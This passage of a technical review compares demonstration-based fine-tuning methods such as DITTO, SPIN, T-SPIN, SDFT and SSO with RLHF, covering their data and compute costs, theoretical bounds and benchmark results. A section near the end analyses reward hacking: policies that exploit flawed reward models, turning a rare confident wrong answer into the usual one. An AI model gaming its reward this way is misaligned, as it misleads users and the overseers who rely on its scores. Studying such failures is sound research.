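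Replacing it with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct shows how much the larger model mattered:

| Starting model | Principle writer | Baseline | SSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-SFT | 72B | 29.5 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3-SFT | 3B | 31.8 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2-SFT | 72B | 37.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2-SFT | 3B | 36.2 | 38.6 |

SSO still worked with the small 3B writer, so it does not need a 72-billion-parameter model. But its lead over the baseline fell by more than half, to 2.2 and 2.4 points, and on MT-Bench Qwen2-SFT scored lower with SSO (8.50) than with the baseline (8.60). The 3B writer had also been through alignment training. No reported run tests independence directly by having the policy write its own principles.

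Even the two SFT starting models had already learned from 3 million examples, nearly a thousand times the number of human-written answers that Yuan and colleagues used. SSO may depend on this training, since a model has to be good at following a principle to produce a useful contrast.

GPT-4-type judges scored AlpacaEval and MT-Bench and also checked the accuracy of the pairs, so any bias they share could make both the data and the final model look better. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) recommends checking such judgements against human judgements where possible, because they can change with the wording of the question and the choice of model. SSO's results on tests with checkable answers are less exposed to this problem. For the two instruct models, SSO beat the baseline on IFEval, GSM8K and MATH by 0.2 to 2.1 points.

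## How much data and computation these methods need

Papers often call these methods "efficient", but the word can refer to four quantities: demonstrations, human judgements, answers the model generates, and training computation. A method that needs less of one usually needs more of another. SPIN needs no human judgements, but the model must answer every prompt again in each round. SSO needs no new demonstrations or human judgements, but it generates several answers per prompt and trains a second copy of the model. Self-Rewarding PPO can use prompts without answers, but only after SFT on a large set of demonstrations.

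Shenfeld and colleagues call SDFT efficient compared with GRPO because it needs only one answer per prompt instead of a group. But SDFT needs more computation than SFT, which generates no answers during training.

### Learning one person's style from a few examples

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, tried to save demonstrations and human judgements at once. They wanted a model to write like one particular person, who is unlikely to provide thousands of examples or comparisons. Their method, DITTO, starts from fewer than ten demonstrations:

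1. Run SFT on the demonstrations, stop early, and keep the result as the reference policy.
2. Sample several answers to each demonstration's prompt from the current model.
3. Build preference pairs by ranking the demonstrations above all samples, and samples from later versions of the model above samples from earlier ones.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO for a few steps, then return to step 2.

If $D_E$ is the set of demonstrations and $D_t$ the set of samples from version $t$ of the model, the ranking is

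$$D_E \succeq D_t \succeq D_{t-1} \succeq \dots \succeq D_0$$

In each batch, 70% of the pairs consist of a demonstration and a current sample, 20% consist of a demonstration and an older sample, and 10% consist of samples from two versions of the model.

Shaikh and colleagues drew ten samples per demonstration and replaced them every ten steps over 40 DPO steps. With seven demonstrations, the model writes 280 answers. Pairing each answer with its demonstration gives 280 possible pairs, and pairing answers from different versions of the model gives another 4,200. But all the information about the person comes from seven texts. Training uses 960 pairs, so each demonstration appears as the winner about 120 times, which makes overfitting an obvious risk.

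The ranking also assumes that the model improves in every round. In the tests, its average score fell slightly in the second round, so some pairs of samples probably had the wrong label.

Shaikh and colleagues claim to prove that DITTO can outperform the demonstrator. Let $J(\pi)$ be the RLHF objective, $\hat\pi$ the trained model and $\pi^*$ the best policy under that objective. Their condition for beating the demonstrations' average reward is

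$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{D_E}[r] > \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

However, $J(\hat\pi)$ equals $J(\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$, by the same algebra that gave the closed form for RLHF. Substituting this turns the condition into $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] > \mathbb{E}_{D_E}[r]$, which is the conclusion itself. The result therefore gives no reason to expect DITTO to meet the condition. Shaikh and colleagues also define the expert as the policy with the highest expected reward, so no model can have a higher expected reward than the expert.

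### DITTO's results

The main tests used texts by 20 people, ten from a collection of students' emails and blog posts and ten from one of news articles. For each person, Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate version of Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven texts. GPT-4 then compared two generated texts with one by that person and chose the more similar. To check GPT-4's judgments, they asked it to tell one student's writing from another's, and it was right 82% of the time.

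They also ran a study with 16 people, many of them doctoral students who were used to writing prompts. Each participant supplied two emails for each of two tasks, and could edit a GPT-4 draft instead of writing from scratch. The participants then compared outputs for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives win rates in percent, and a dash means the test did not include that method.

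| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | – | – | 46.9 |
| Mistral, no examples | 27.3 | 18.1 | – |
| Mistral, examples in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 | – |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 | – |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |

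Each column averages 50%, as expected if every score is a method's win rate against all the others in the test. DITTO's 71.7% therefore includes easy wins over models that had seen no examples, and does not measure how often it beat SFT directly.

Averaged over the two collections, DITTO scored 11.7 points above SFT, 20.2 above SPIN and 33.5 above Mistral with examples in its prompt. The paper's results section gives the lead over SPIN as 9.3 points, which does not match its table. DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant on the emails and blog posts.

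SFT's results varied widely between people. On the emails and blog posts, its win rate was 18.1% for one student and 86.1% for another, while DITTO's ranged from 58.3% to 81.9%. Shaikh and colleagues used one person from each collection to choose the training settings for everyone. Choosing SFT's stopping point separately for each person might have narrowed the gap.

Participants in the user study made 320 comparisons. They preferred DITTO in 88 of the 128 that included it and SFT in 71 of its 128, but only 32 comparisons were directly between the two. The difference was statistically significant, though the sample is small and unusual.

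### Why SPIN does badly with seven demonstrations

SPIN scored below SFT on both collections. Shaikh and colleagues tested possible reasons by changing one part of DITTO at a time on the emails and blog posts:

| Version | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1 |
| No pairs of samples from different versions | 68.1 |
| No pairs with older samples as the loser to a demonstration | 63.6 |
| All samples drawn at the start | 57.3 |
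| Reference policy updated each round, as in SPIN | 45.8 |

Updating the reference policy did the most harm. A fixed reference limits how far the model can move over the whole of training, whereas an updated one limits only how far it can move in each round. Training on 50,000 demonstrations also restrains the model to some extent. Training on seven texts restrains it much less, so the model can keep moving towards their accidental features.

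Generated answers can make up for some of the missing demonstrations. Increasing the demonstrations from one to seven raised DITTO's win rate by 15% of its initial value, and most of that gain came from the first three. Increasing the samples per demonstration from two to ten raised it by 21%. More than ten samples added little, and more than six rounds made the results worse.

### Demonstrations against preference labels

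Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with preference pairs. One of them wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of answers from Mistral. DPO on the 500 pairs fell far short of DITTO. When the pairs came from a model already trained with SFT on the four demonstrations, 500 labels were still not enough to match DITTO.

A likely reason is that an email someone wrote shows directly how they write, while their choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information. If both answers sound like a typical chatbot, the choice doesn't show how the person writes.

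This supports using demonstrations to teach a personal style, but it is weak evidence for the paper's general claim that demonstrations are ten times as efficient. It comes from one person, who was also an author of the paper, and each win rate is based on 20 comparisons. Counting examples also overstates the saving in human effort. The paper does not report how long the emails or comparisons took, but if an email takes five minutes and a comparison takes 20 seconds, four emails take 20 minutes and 500 comparisons take nearly three hours. That is a ratio of about 8 to 1 in time, compared with 125 to 1 in the number of examples.

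### What DITTO spends instead

With seven demonstrations, DITTO took 15 minutes to train and SFT took two. Most of the extra time was spent generating answers. An extra 13 minutes is little for one person, but a company would need that much more training time for every user.

DITTO also causes forgetting. Some trained models refused to write programs, replying that they did not know how. One model, trained on a single person's writing, solved 13% of HumanEval programming problems, down from 31% before training. DITTO trains only a LoRA adapter, a small addition to the network, so a developer can switch it off. When Shaikh and colleagues used the original model to classify whether each request needed the adapter, the score returned to 31%. This prevents the loss of ability on requests unrelated to the person's writing, but it does not restore the abilities of the adapted model.

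The count of seven demonstrations also excludes the model's earlier training. When Shaikh and colleagues used SFT and prompting with the pre-trained version of Mistral, which had not learned to follow instructions, the outputs won only about 10% of comparisons against DITTO's. They suspect that a model cannot learn both to follow instructions and to imitate a style from a handful of texts. They did not test DITTO on other model families or sizes.

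### Does T-SPIN need only a quarter of the data?

Wang and colleagues report that T-SPIN, which adds the initial model's answers as a third level of quality, matches or beats SFT on 200,000 UltraChat demonstrations while using only 50,000 of them. On the SFT version of Mistral-7B, T-SPIN averaged 42.56 after two rounds, compared with 42.01 for SFT on the full set.

T-SPIN's lead over SFT depends on one benchmark, the instruction-following test IFEval, where T-SPIN scored 26.98 and SFT scored 19.31. On the other nine benchmarks, SFT averaged slightly higher, at 44.53 against 44.29.

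The starting model had already been trained on all 200,000 dialogues during SFT, so T-SPIN benefited from the full set. The experiment shows that T-SPIN can improve a model further by reusing some of its SFT demonstrations, but not that the other 150,000 were unnecessary.

The pre-trained version of Mistral-7B gives a cleaner test. SFT on 200,000 demonstrations raised its average score from 42.51 to 44.17. T-SPIN, using 50,000 demonstrations, was still below SFT after two rounds, at 43.32, but reached 44.90 after four and 45.02 after five. This supports the claim that T-SPIN needs less data, but only when it runs for more rounds. Over five rounds, the model must generate at least 250,000 answers, which is more than the 150,000 demonstrations they replace.

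A fair control would give SFT the same 50,000 demonstrations, the same starting model and similar computation. Wang and colleagues report part of this comparison for the model that had already been through SFT. Further SFT on 50,000 demonstrations gave it an average score of 40.65, almost two points below T-SPIN. But that run made two passes, so it trained on 100,000 answers. If each T-SPIN round makes one pass, two rounds train on about 250,000 answers, because every prompt comes with two answers in the first round and three in the second. Extra passes of SFT might not help and could cause overfitting, so a developer would need to test several lengths of training. Running T-SPIN on all 200,000 demonstrations would also show whether its advantage lasts when data is plentiful.

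### The cost of generating answers during training

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, SDFT required about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of SFT. A rough estimate, not from the paper, shows where the extra computation goes. Let one unit be the computation needed to run a token through the network once. Working out how to change the parameters takes about two more units, so SFT uses three units per token. SDFT uses five: one to generate the token, one for the teacher's prediction and three to train the student.

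For answers of equal length, the ratio is therefore about 1.7. It rises to 2.5 if the student's answers are 1.5 times as long as the demonstrations. Processing the demonstration in the teacher's prompt adds more computation. Training time grows more than computation because a model must generate tokens one after another, while SFT can process all the tokens of a demonstration at once.

By the same estimate, one pass of SPIN takes about three times as much computation as SFT. Generating an answer takes one unit of computation per token, training on both the answer and the demonstration takes six, and computing the reference policy's probabilities for both takes two.

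SDFT also benefits from more passes over the data than SFT does. Shenfeld and colleagues typically used two passes for new skills and four for new facts, whereas SFT usually stopped improving after one. If their computation ratios compare equal numbers of passes, a developer would need about five to ten times as much computation for SDFT as for SFT.

The SDFT paper argues that SFT followed by a repair stage is a fairer comparison, since repair also generates answers, and that SDFT can take less time in total. That is reasonable for a developer who needs to preserve earlier abilities, but the paper gives no timings for SFT plus repair. Sampling several answers per prompt helped DITTO but did not noticeably improve SDFT. This may be because SDFT gets a target for every token of an answer, while DITTO gets one comparison from each pair of answers.

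### When SFT already uses its data well

More expensive methods are worth using only if SFT wastes some of the information in the demonstrations. The result by Foster and colleagues that longer answers need not require more demonstrations rests on explicit bounds. Suppose training chooses among $N$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert, using $n$ independent demonstrations. If the total reward for an answer lies between 0 and $R$, the learner's shortfall is, apart from constants, at most

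$$R\,\frac{\log N}{n}\quad\text{for a deterministic expert,}\qquad R\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}\quad\text{in general}$$

Halving the shortfall takes twice as many demonstrations if the expert always gives the same answer to a prompt, and up to four times as many if the expert's answers vary. Neither bound includes the length of the answer.

In the deterministic case, a candidate that gives the wrong answer to a share $\delta$ of prompts agrees with all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-\delta)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\delta n}$. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, the chance that at least one candidate with a 2% error rate matches all of them is about 0.2%. The length of the answers doesn't matter, because the argument treats each complete answer as either right or wrong.

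Language models meet some of these conditions. They use the same parameters at every position, so $N$ does not grow with the length of the answer. The reward is bounded if people judge the answer as a whole, for example as correct or incorrect. But it is much less likely that a model with 7 billion parameters can exactly represent a human writer or a much larger model, and training stops before it finds the best candidate.

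The bounds are far too loose to predict how many demonstrations a language model needs. For a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, the number of candidates $N$ is so large that $\log N$ is about 78 billion. With 200,000 demonstrations, the first bound allows a shortfall about 390,000 times the largest possible reward. With seven demonstrations, it would need fewer than about 1,100 candidates to give a useful guarantee, even ignoring its constants. DITTO can learn from seven texts because earlier training has already made most of the $N$ candidates implausible.

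### When the model cannot represent the expert

When the expert may not be among the candidate policies, the length of the answer can matter again. In the worst cases that Rohatgi and colleagues constructed, next-token training on 500-token answers could return a policy at a squared distance of about 0.05 from the expert, even when the best available policy is at 0.0001.

This gap would remain even with unlimited demonstrations. The demonstrations contain enough information for a learner with unlimited computation to find a policy within a constant factor of the best one, but finding it in a reasonable time is difficult. Rohatgi and colleagues conclude that efficient algorithms have little hope of doing much better than next-token training in the worst case.

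Rohatgi and colleagues' result is relevant to methods that train a model on its own answers, because those answers contain no new information about the demonstrator. Generating them can only help the model make better use of the demonstrations it has. The result rules out a large improvement that is both efficient and guaranteed in every case, but it still allows improvements on ordinary text, which may be much easier than their constructed examples. They question whether their measure of misfit is meaningful for language models, and leave open whether some forms of access to the demonstrator could avoid the problem.

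### Requirements of the main methods

GSIL, SPACE and SPIF have much the same requirements as SPIN. All four compare the new policy with the previous version of the model. That version is fixed for a whole round, so a developer can compute its probabilities once and store them instead of keeping the model in memory. SDFT's teacher changes during training, so it has to stay available.

The table gives the settings of the main experiments. The entries for Self-Rewarding PPO and SSO describe their extra training stages because those stages account for most of the added computation.

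| Method | Demonstrations | Extra prompts | Samples per prompt | Extra models during training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50,000 to 200,000 in the T-SPIN comparison | None | None | None | Baseline |
| SPIN | 50,000 | None | 1 per round | Previous version, or its stored probabilities | Slightly less than T-SPIN |
| T-SPIN | 50,000 | None | 1 per round, plus 1 from the initial model | None | Ratio to SFT not reported |
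| DITTO | 7, or 4 in the user study | None | 10 per round, 40 in all | Fixed SFT version | 15 minutes, against 2 for SFT |
| SDFT | About 20,000 for the medical task | None | 1 per pass | Slowly updated teacher copy | About 2.5 times the computation and 4 times the training time of SFT |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | About 326,000 | UltraFeedback prompts | At least 1 per pass | Fixed pre-trained and SFT versions | Two or three passes of PPO after SFT |
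| SSO | None beyond the starting model's | About 60,000 | 2 for the policy, plus 3 for each of 8,000 generator prompts | Data generator and a principle writer | Trains the generator as well as the policy |

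## Comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so training on their comparisons can make a model better than the people who wrote its demonstrations. But comparisons help only if the answers being compared include a good one, and a demonstration can supply a good answer that the model would almost never write itself.

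Suppose a model's answers to a prompt are poor 50% of the time, good 45% and excellent 5%, and the demonstrator always writes good ones. A model that imitated the demonstrator exactly would always give good answers and never excellent ones. If comparisons gave poor, good and excellent answers rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the closed-form solution for RLHF with $\beta = 0.5$ would make about 42% of the answers excellent, 51% good and 8% poor. The average reward would be 1.34, compared with 1 for imitation.

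If the model instead writes the excellent answer only once in a million attempts, the same reward multiplies that probability by about 55 before rescaling, so the answer remains very rare. Annotators would probably never see it anyway. Demonstrating the answer would help much more.

Comparisons also stop helping when annotators can't tell excellent answers from good ones. Xiang and colleagues cite annotators' limited abilities as one reason to look for ways to get preference data automatically.

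### Why does a reward model help?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why RLHF tends to work better than training directly on recorded preference pairs. The advantage is puzzling because the reward model learns only from those pairs, and the answers that the policy later samples contain no new human judgements. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, neither training the reward model nor sampling from the policy can add information about what people prefer.

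They also prove that, under ideal conditions, the reward model makes no difference. Let each policy define a reward equal to the log-probability that it gives an answer:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y|x)$$

Suppose a developer fits a reward of the form $r_\pi = \log \pi$ to the recorded comparisons by maximum likelihood, then finds the policy that maximises this reward plus an entropy bonus. The best policy for any reward $r$ is proportional to $\exp(r)$, and $\exp(r_\pi)$ is $\pi$, so reinforcement learning returns the same policy as direct training on the comparisons. The proof assumes exact optimisation, and that the reward models can express the same set of rewards as the policies. A similar theorem covers DPO and the usual KL penalty.

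Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO by training Pythia models to summarise internet posts. The offline version learned from recorded human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and used the highest- and lowest-ranked as a pair. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same settings. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whatever share of the comparisons they used. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

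### The generation-verification argument

Swamy and colleagues explain this advantage with an argument that has three premises:

1. For many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than writing one. To judge a route through a maze, a person checks that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To find the route, they need the right turn at every junction.
2. A neural network can learn a simple function from fewer examples than a complicated one, even if it is large enough to represent both. A limited set of comparisons can therefore teach a network to judge well before it can teach one to write well.
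3. Given a reward, reinforcement learning can find a good policy for it. This takes computation but no more human labels.

If all three hold, RLHF has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Direct training has to search all policies, so it needs more comparisons to find an equally good one.

DPO also learns a reward, but without the same advantage, because its reward is a sum of per-token log-ratios, and the log-ratio for an early token has to reflect how good the possible continuations are. Learning such a reward is as hard as learning to write. A formula converts between rewards and policies, but computing a reward from a policy takes only a logarithm, while computing a policy from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

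### How well do the experiments support it?

To test the first premise, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as models the same size as the policy, and larger ones were no better. This would be expected if summaries are easy to judge, but errors in the human labels could also have kept the larger models from doing better.

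The evidence for the second premise is more direct. Swamy and colleagues trained several reward models from the same network on the same data. One that scored whole summaries predicted unseen preferences more accurately than one that added up token scores, and DPO's reward was the least accurate. The models ranked in the same order when they were used to choose among many sampled summaries.

If the argument is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by limiting summaries to two words. A round of online training after offline DPO then raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most. In a second test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Online training brought no improvement, although another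 pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

Both results agree with the prediction, but other explanations are possible. Two-word summaries also leave less room for errors to compound. ROUGE-L depends on a reference summary that the reward model does not see, so the reward model's scores may have been too inaccurate to help. Directly measuring the complexity of the reward models and policies would be more convincing, and Swamy and colleagues suggest this as future work.

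Swamy and colleagues also tested other explanations. Adding prompts to nearly triple the training set barely changed the win rate, which suggests that online training does not help mainly by providing more samples. A further round of online training still helped when every recorded answer came from one SFT model, so the advantage of reward models does not seem to depend on learning from more varied data. The researchers do not claim to have ruled out either factor completely.

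The prediction that direct training should catch up with enough comparisons is hard to refute. The gap did not shrink as the data grew, and Swamy and colleagues infer that summarisation would need far more comparisons than they had. That may be true, but they could give the same explanation at any dataset size. The experiments also cover only one kind of task and one family of models.

### What the argument means for demonstrations

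Swamy and colleagues note that a similar argument applies to learning from demonstrations. The argument is therefore a reason to learn a separate judge from either preferences or demonstrations. Among the demonstration methods, it is a reason to prefer those that teach reasoning with learned critics.

It offers less support for SPIN and GSIL, which score answers by the policy's own log-ratio. Swamy and colleagues prove that a version of SPIN with a linear loss and samples from the current policy has the same average gradient as SFT throughout training. The earlier calculation for ordinary SPIN covered only the start of a round.

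Self-Rewarding PPO uses reinforcement learning, but its reward is a log-ratio between two policies, so that reward should be about as hard to learn as the SFT policy itself. If the argument is right, the method's gains probably come from the extra prompts or from moving further in the direction of SFT, rather than from an easily learned reward.

### SPIN against DPO

Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with a DPO model that started from the same SFT model and was trained on 62,000 preference pairs. They also ran DPO on those pairs after the fourth round of SPIN.

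| Benchmark | Start | DPO | SPIN, round 4 | SPIN, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 60.41 | 63.65 | 65.87 | 66.47 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.73 | 55.19 | 54.90 | 60.07 |
| WinoGrande | 74.19 | 72.61 | 73.72 | 78.06 |
| GSM8K | 26.76 | 33.43 | 38.97 | 37.98 |
| HellaSwag | 82.85 | 84.44 | 85.54 | 86.17 |
| MMLU | 60.92 | 58.52 | 59.99 | 59.68 |

SPIN's average is 1.86 points higher than DPO's, and GSM8K accounts for half of that lead. The lead is weak evidence against preference data because, in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, two more passes of SFT on the same dialogues raised the GSM8K score to 42.25, above every GSM8K score in this table.

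The comparison controls for the starting model but not for the prompts or computation. SPIN's four rounds took about 36 hours on eight GPUs, including the time to generate answers. At the same training speed, one pass over the 62,000 preference pairs would take less than three hours.

The last column suggests that the two kinds of data complement each other. Adding DPO after SPIN raised the TruthfulQA score by more than five points, probably because GPT-4 had scored the answers partly for truthfulness. Chen and colleagues give the combined model an average of 64.05, but the six scores in their table average 64.74, so at least one figure is wrong. The WinoGrande score is the most suspicious, because it also rose a lot but they call only the TruthfulQA gain notable.

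### GSIL against DPO

Xiao and colleagues report that GSIL with the logistic loss also beat DPO, including on mathematics, reasoning and coding. Both methods used UltraFeedback, so their prompts were more closely matched than in the SPIN comparison.

However, the experiment tests whether GSIL or DPO makes better use of answers that GPT-4 has already selected. It does not compare demonstrations with preferences, because both methods use the answer that GPT-4 rated highest as the good example. They differ in their losses and their bad examples. DPO's bad example is one of the other three answers, chosen at random, while GSIL's is an answer from the model in training.

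### Self-Rewarding PPO against a preference reward

Of these tests, only Zhang and colleagues' includes an online preference baseline. After SFT of Llama3-8B, they ran PPO with either their own reward, derived from the SFT model, or a public reward model trained on preferences. The table shows the instruction-following scores on IFEval.

| Method | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, two passes | 28.42 | 28.30 |
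| SFT, six passes | 34.77 | 32.13 |
| PPO with the preference reward model | 31.06 | 30.22 |
| Self-Rewarding PPO | 41.49 | 37.41 |

Self-Rewarding PPO leads by more than 10 points on the loose score and about 7 on the strict one. But the preference baseline also scored below plain SFT with six passes, so it was not a strong baseline. Zhang and colleagues give no GPQA or AlpacaEval scores for it. The missing AlpacaEval score matters more, because AlpacaEval measures which answers a judge prefers, which is what the preference reward model learned to predict.

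They suggest that their reward works better because it comes from the model in training and can detect small differences between its answers. Another possible explanation is that the rewards differ in scale. In the RLHF objective, doubling the reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL penalty. A sum of log-ratios over a long answer can vary much more than a typical reward model's score, so a penalty that suits one reward may be far too strong for the other. Separating these explanations would require tuning the penalty for each reward.

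### SSO against annotated preferences

Xiang and colleagues compared SSO with training on UltraFeedback's labelled pairs ("Labelled" in the table), using the same prompts, starting models and preference loss for both. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two losses, and GSM8K accuracy with DPO.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, DPO: labelled | SSO | AlpacaEval, IPO: labelled | SSO | GSM8K, DPO: labelled | SSO |
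|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-SFT | 22.0 | 35.0 | 48.1 | 51.4 | 78.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-SFT | 20.2 | 43.0 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 23.8 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 20.4 | 36.5 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 82.3 | 78.5 |

SSO's average lead over labelled data on AlpacaEval is 13.4 points with DPO but less than one point with IPO, where the labelled data scores higher on Qwen2-Instruct. For Llama-3-SFT, switching from DPO to IPO raised the labelled data's score by 26 points, twice SSO's lead with DPO. The labels evidently contained useful information that DPO, at these settings, mostly failed to extract, so the DPO results are not a reliable measure of how useful preference labels are.

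Labelled data also does better than SSO on some tests with checkable answers. It scores 3.8 points higher on GSM8K for Qwen2-Instruct and slightly higher on IFEval with DPO for both instruct models. SSO scores higher on MATH for three of the four models and ties on the other.

Xiang and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback's labelled pairs and another on SSO's pairs, and the two scored 79.5 and 80.0 on RewardBench. SSO's pairs led to a higher score for reasoning (88.3 against 80.2), but UltraFeedback's led to higher scores for ordinary chat, difficult chat and safety. When they added each set to Skywork, a larger collection of labelled preferences, the overall score rose from 84.5 to 86.3 with SSO and to 85.1 with UltraFeedback. A developer who already has labels may therefore still benefit from adding pairs that the model writes.

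### What the preference baselines leave out

These preference baselines share several weaknesses:

| Test | Baseline samples new answers | Who judged the training answers | Who wrote the judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN against DPO | No | GPT-4 | Various other models |
| GSIL against DPO | No | GPT-4 | Various other models |
| Self-Rewarding PPO against PPO | Yes | A fixed preference reward model | The policy in training |
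| SSO against DPO or IPO | No | GPT-4 | Various other models |

The lack of new samples probably matters a lot. In the summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues, an offline baseline would have scored 10 to 12 points below what the same labels could achieve. The gap may differ on other tasks, but this one is similar in size to some of the leads reported for SPIN's successors and SSO.

Recorded answers from other models also have the off-policy problem that SSO was designed to avoid. Xiang and colleagues suggest this problem as a reason for UltraFeedback's weak results with DPO. SPIN, GSIL and SSO take their rejected answers from the model itself or a close copy, an advantage unrelated to their use of demonstrations. RLHF can have the same advantage if developers collect comparisons of the current policy's answers.

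Because GPT-4 was the judge, these tests are comparisons with AI feedback. Human annotators might have given better or worse labels, and would probably have made different mistakes. Xiao and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which plain SFT on demonstrations could produce a better model than preference training with AI feedback. Beating preference training with AI feedback therefore does not show that a method matches training with human feedback.

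None of the four tests includes large-scale online RLHF, in which people keep judging new answers as the policy changes. A fairer test would have one group of people write demonstrations while another spends the same number of hours comparing the current model's answers. Both models would start from the same point and train with similar amounts of computation, and a third group would judge the results.

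### Exploited rewards and inherited mistakes

RLHF and imitation tend to fail in different ways. Suppose a model gives a confident but wrong answer 2% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 1 point higher than a correct one. The best policy under this reward gives the wrong answer 13% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. A small error in the reward can thus turn a rare mistake into the model's usual behaviour if $\beta$ is low enough.

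A model that matched its demonstrations exactly would make mistakes as often as the demonstrator. If the demonstrator made a particular mistake 2% of the time, the model would too, and more training on the same data would not change that rate.

Reward model exploitation is also easier to notice than a mistake inherited from the demonstrations. When a policy exploits a reward model, the reward rises while people's opinion of the answers falls, so regular human checks can reveal the problem. An inherited mistake gives no such warning, because the SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the demonstrations, including their mistakes.

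The division is not strict, however. A reward model can learn annotators' biases. Xiao and colleagues note that DPO can over-optimise too, even though it has no separate reward model. Policies can also exploit rewards derived from demonstrations, as happened with Self-Rewarding PPO and the learned critics, so replacing preference labels with demonstrations does not by itself prevent reward hacking.

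### How developers combine the methods

Developers can use both demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues observed in March 2025 that training for the most capable models had almost always involved a reward model followed by online reinforcement learning. They add that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two models trained to reason at length, also used on-policy reinforcement learning.

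The developers' own reports describe more varied procedures. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes repeated rounds of training. In each round, a reward model picks the best of several sampled answers, and Llama 3 is trained on these with SFT, then on preference pairs with DPO. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes SFT on a few thousand worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek then ran SFT on about 600,000 selected answers from the resulting model and 200,000 other examples, and finished with another stage of reinforcement learning. It also trained smaller models on these 800,000 examples with SFT alone.

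Both developers therefore trained models on selected samples of their own answers, alongside preferences or checkable rewards. Neither report describes using SPIN or GSIL. Researchers at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, co-wrote the SSO paper, and researchers at Amazon co-wrote the Self-Rewarding PPO paper. This shows that large companies are interested in the methods, but not that their products use them.
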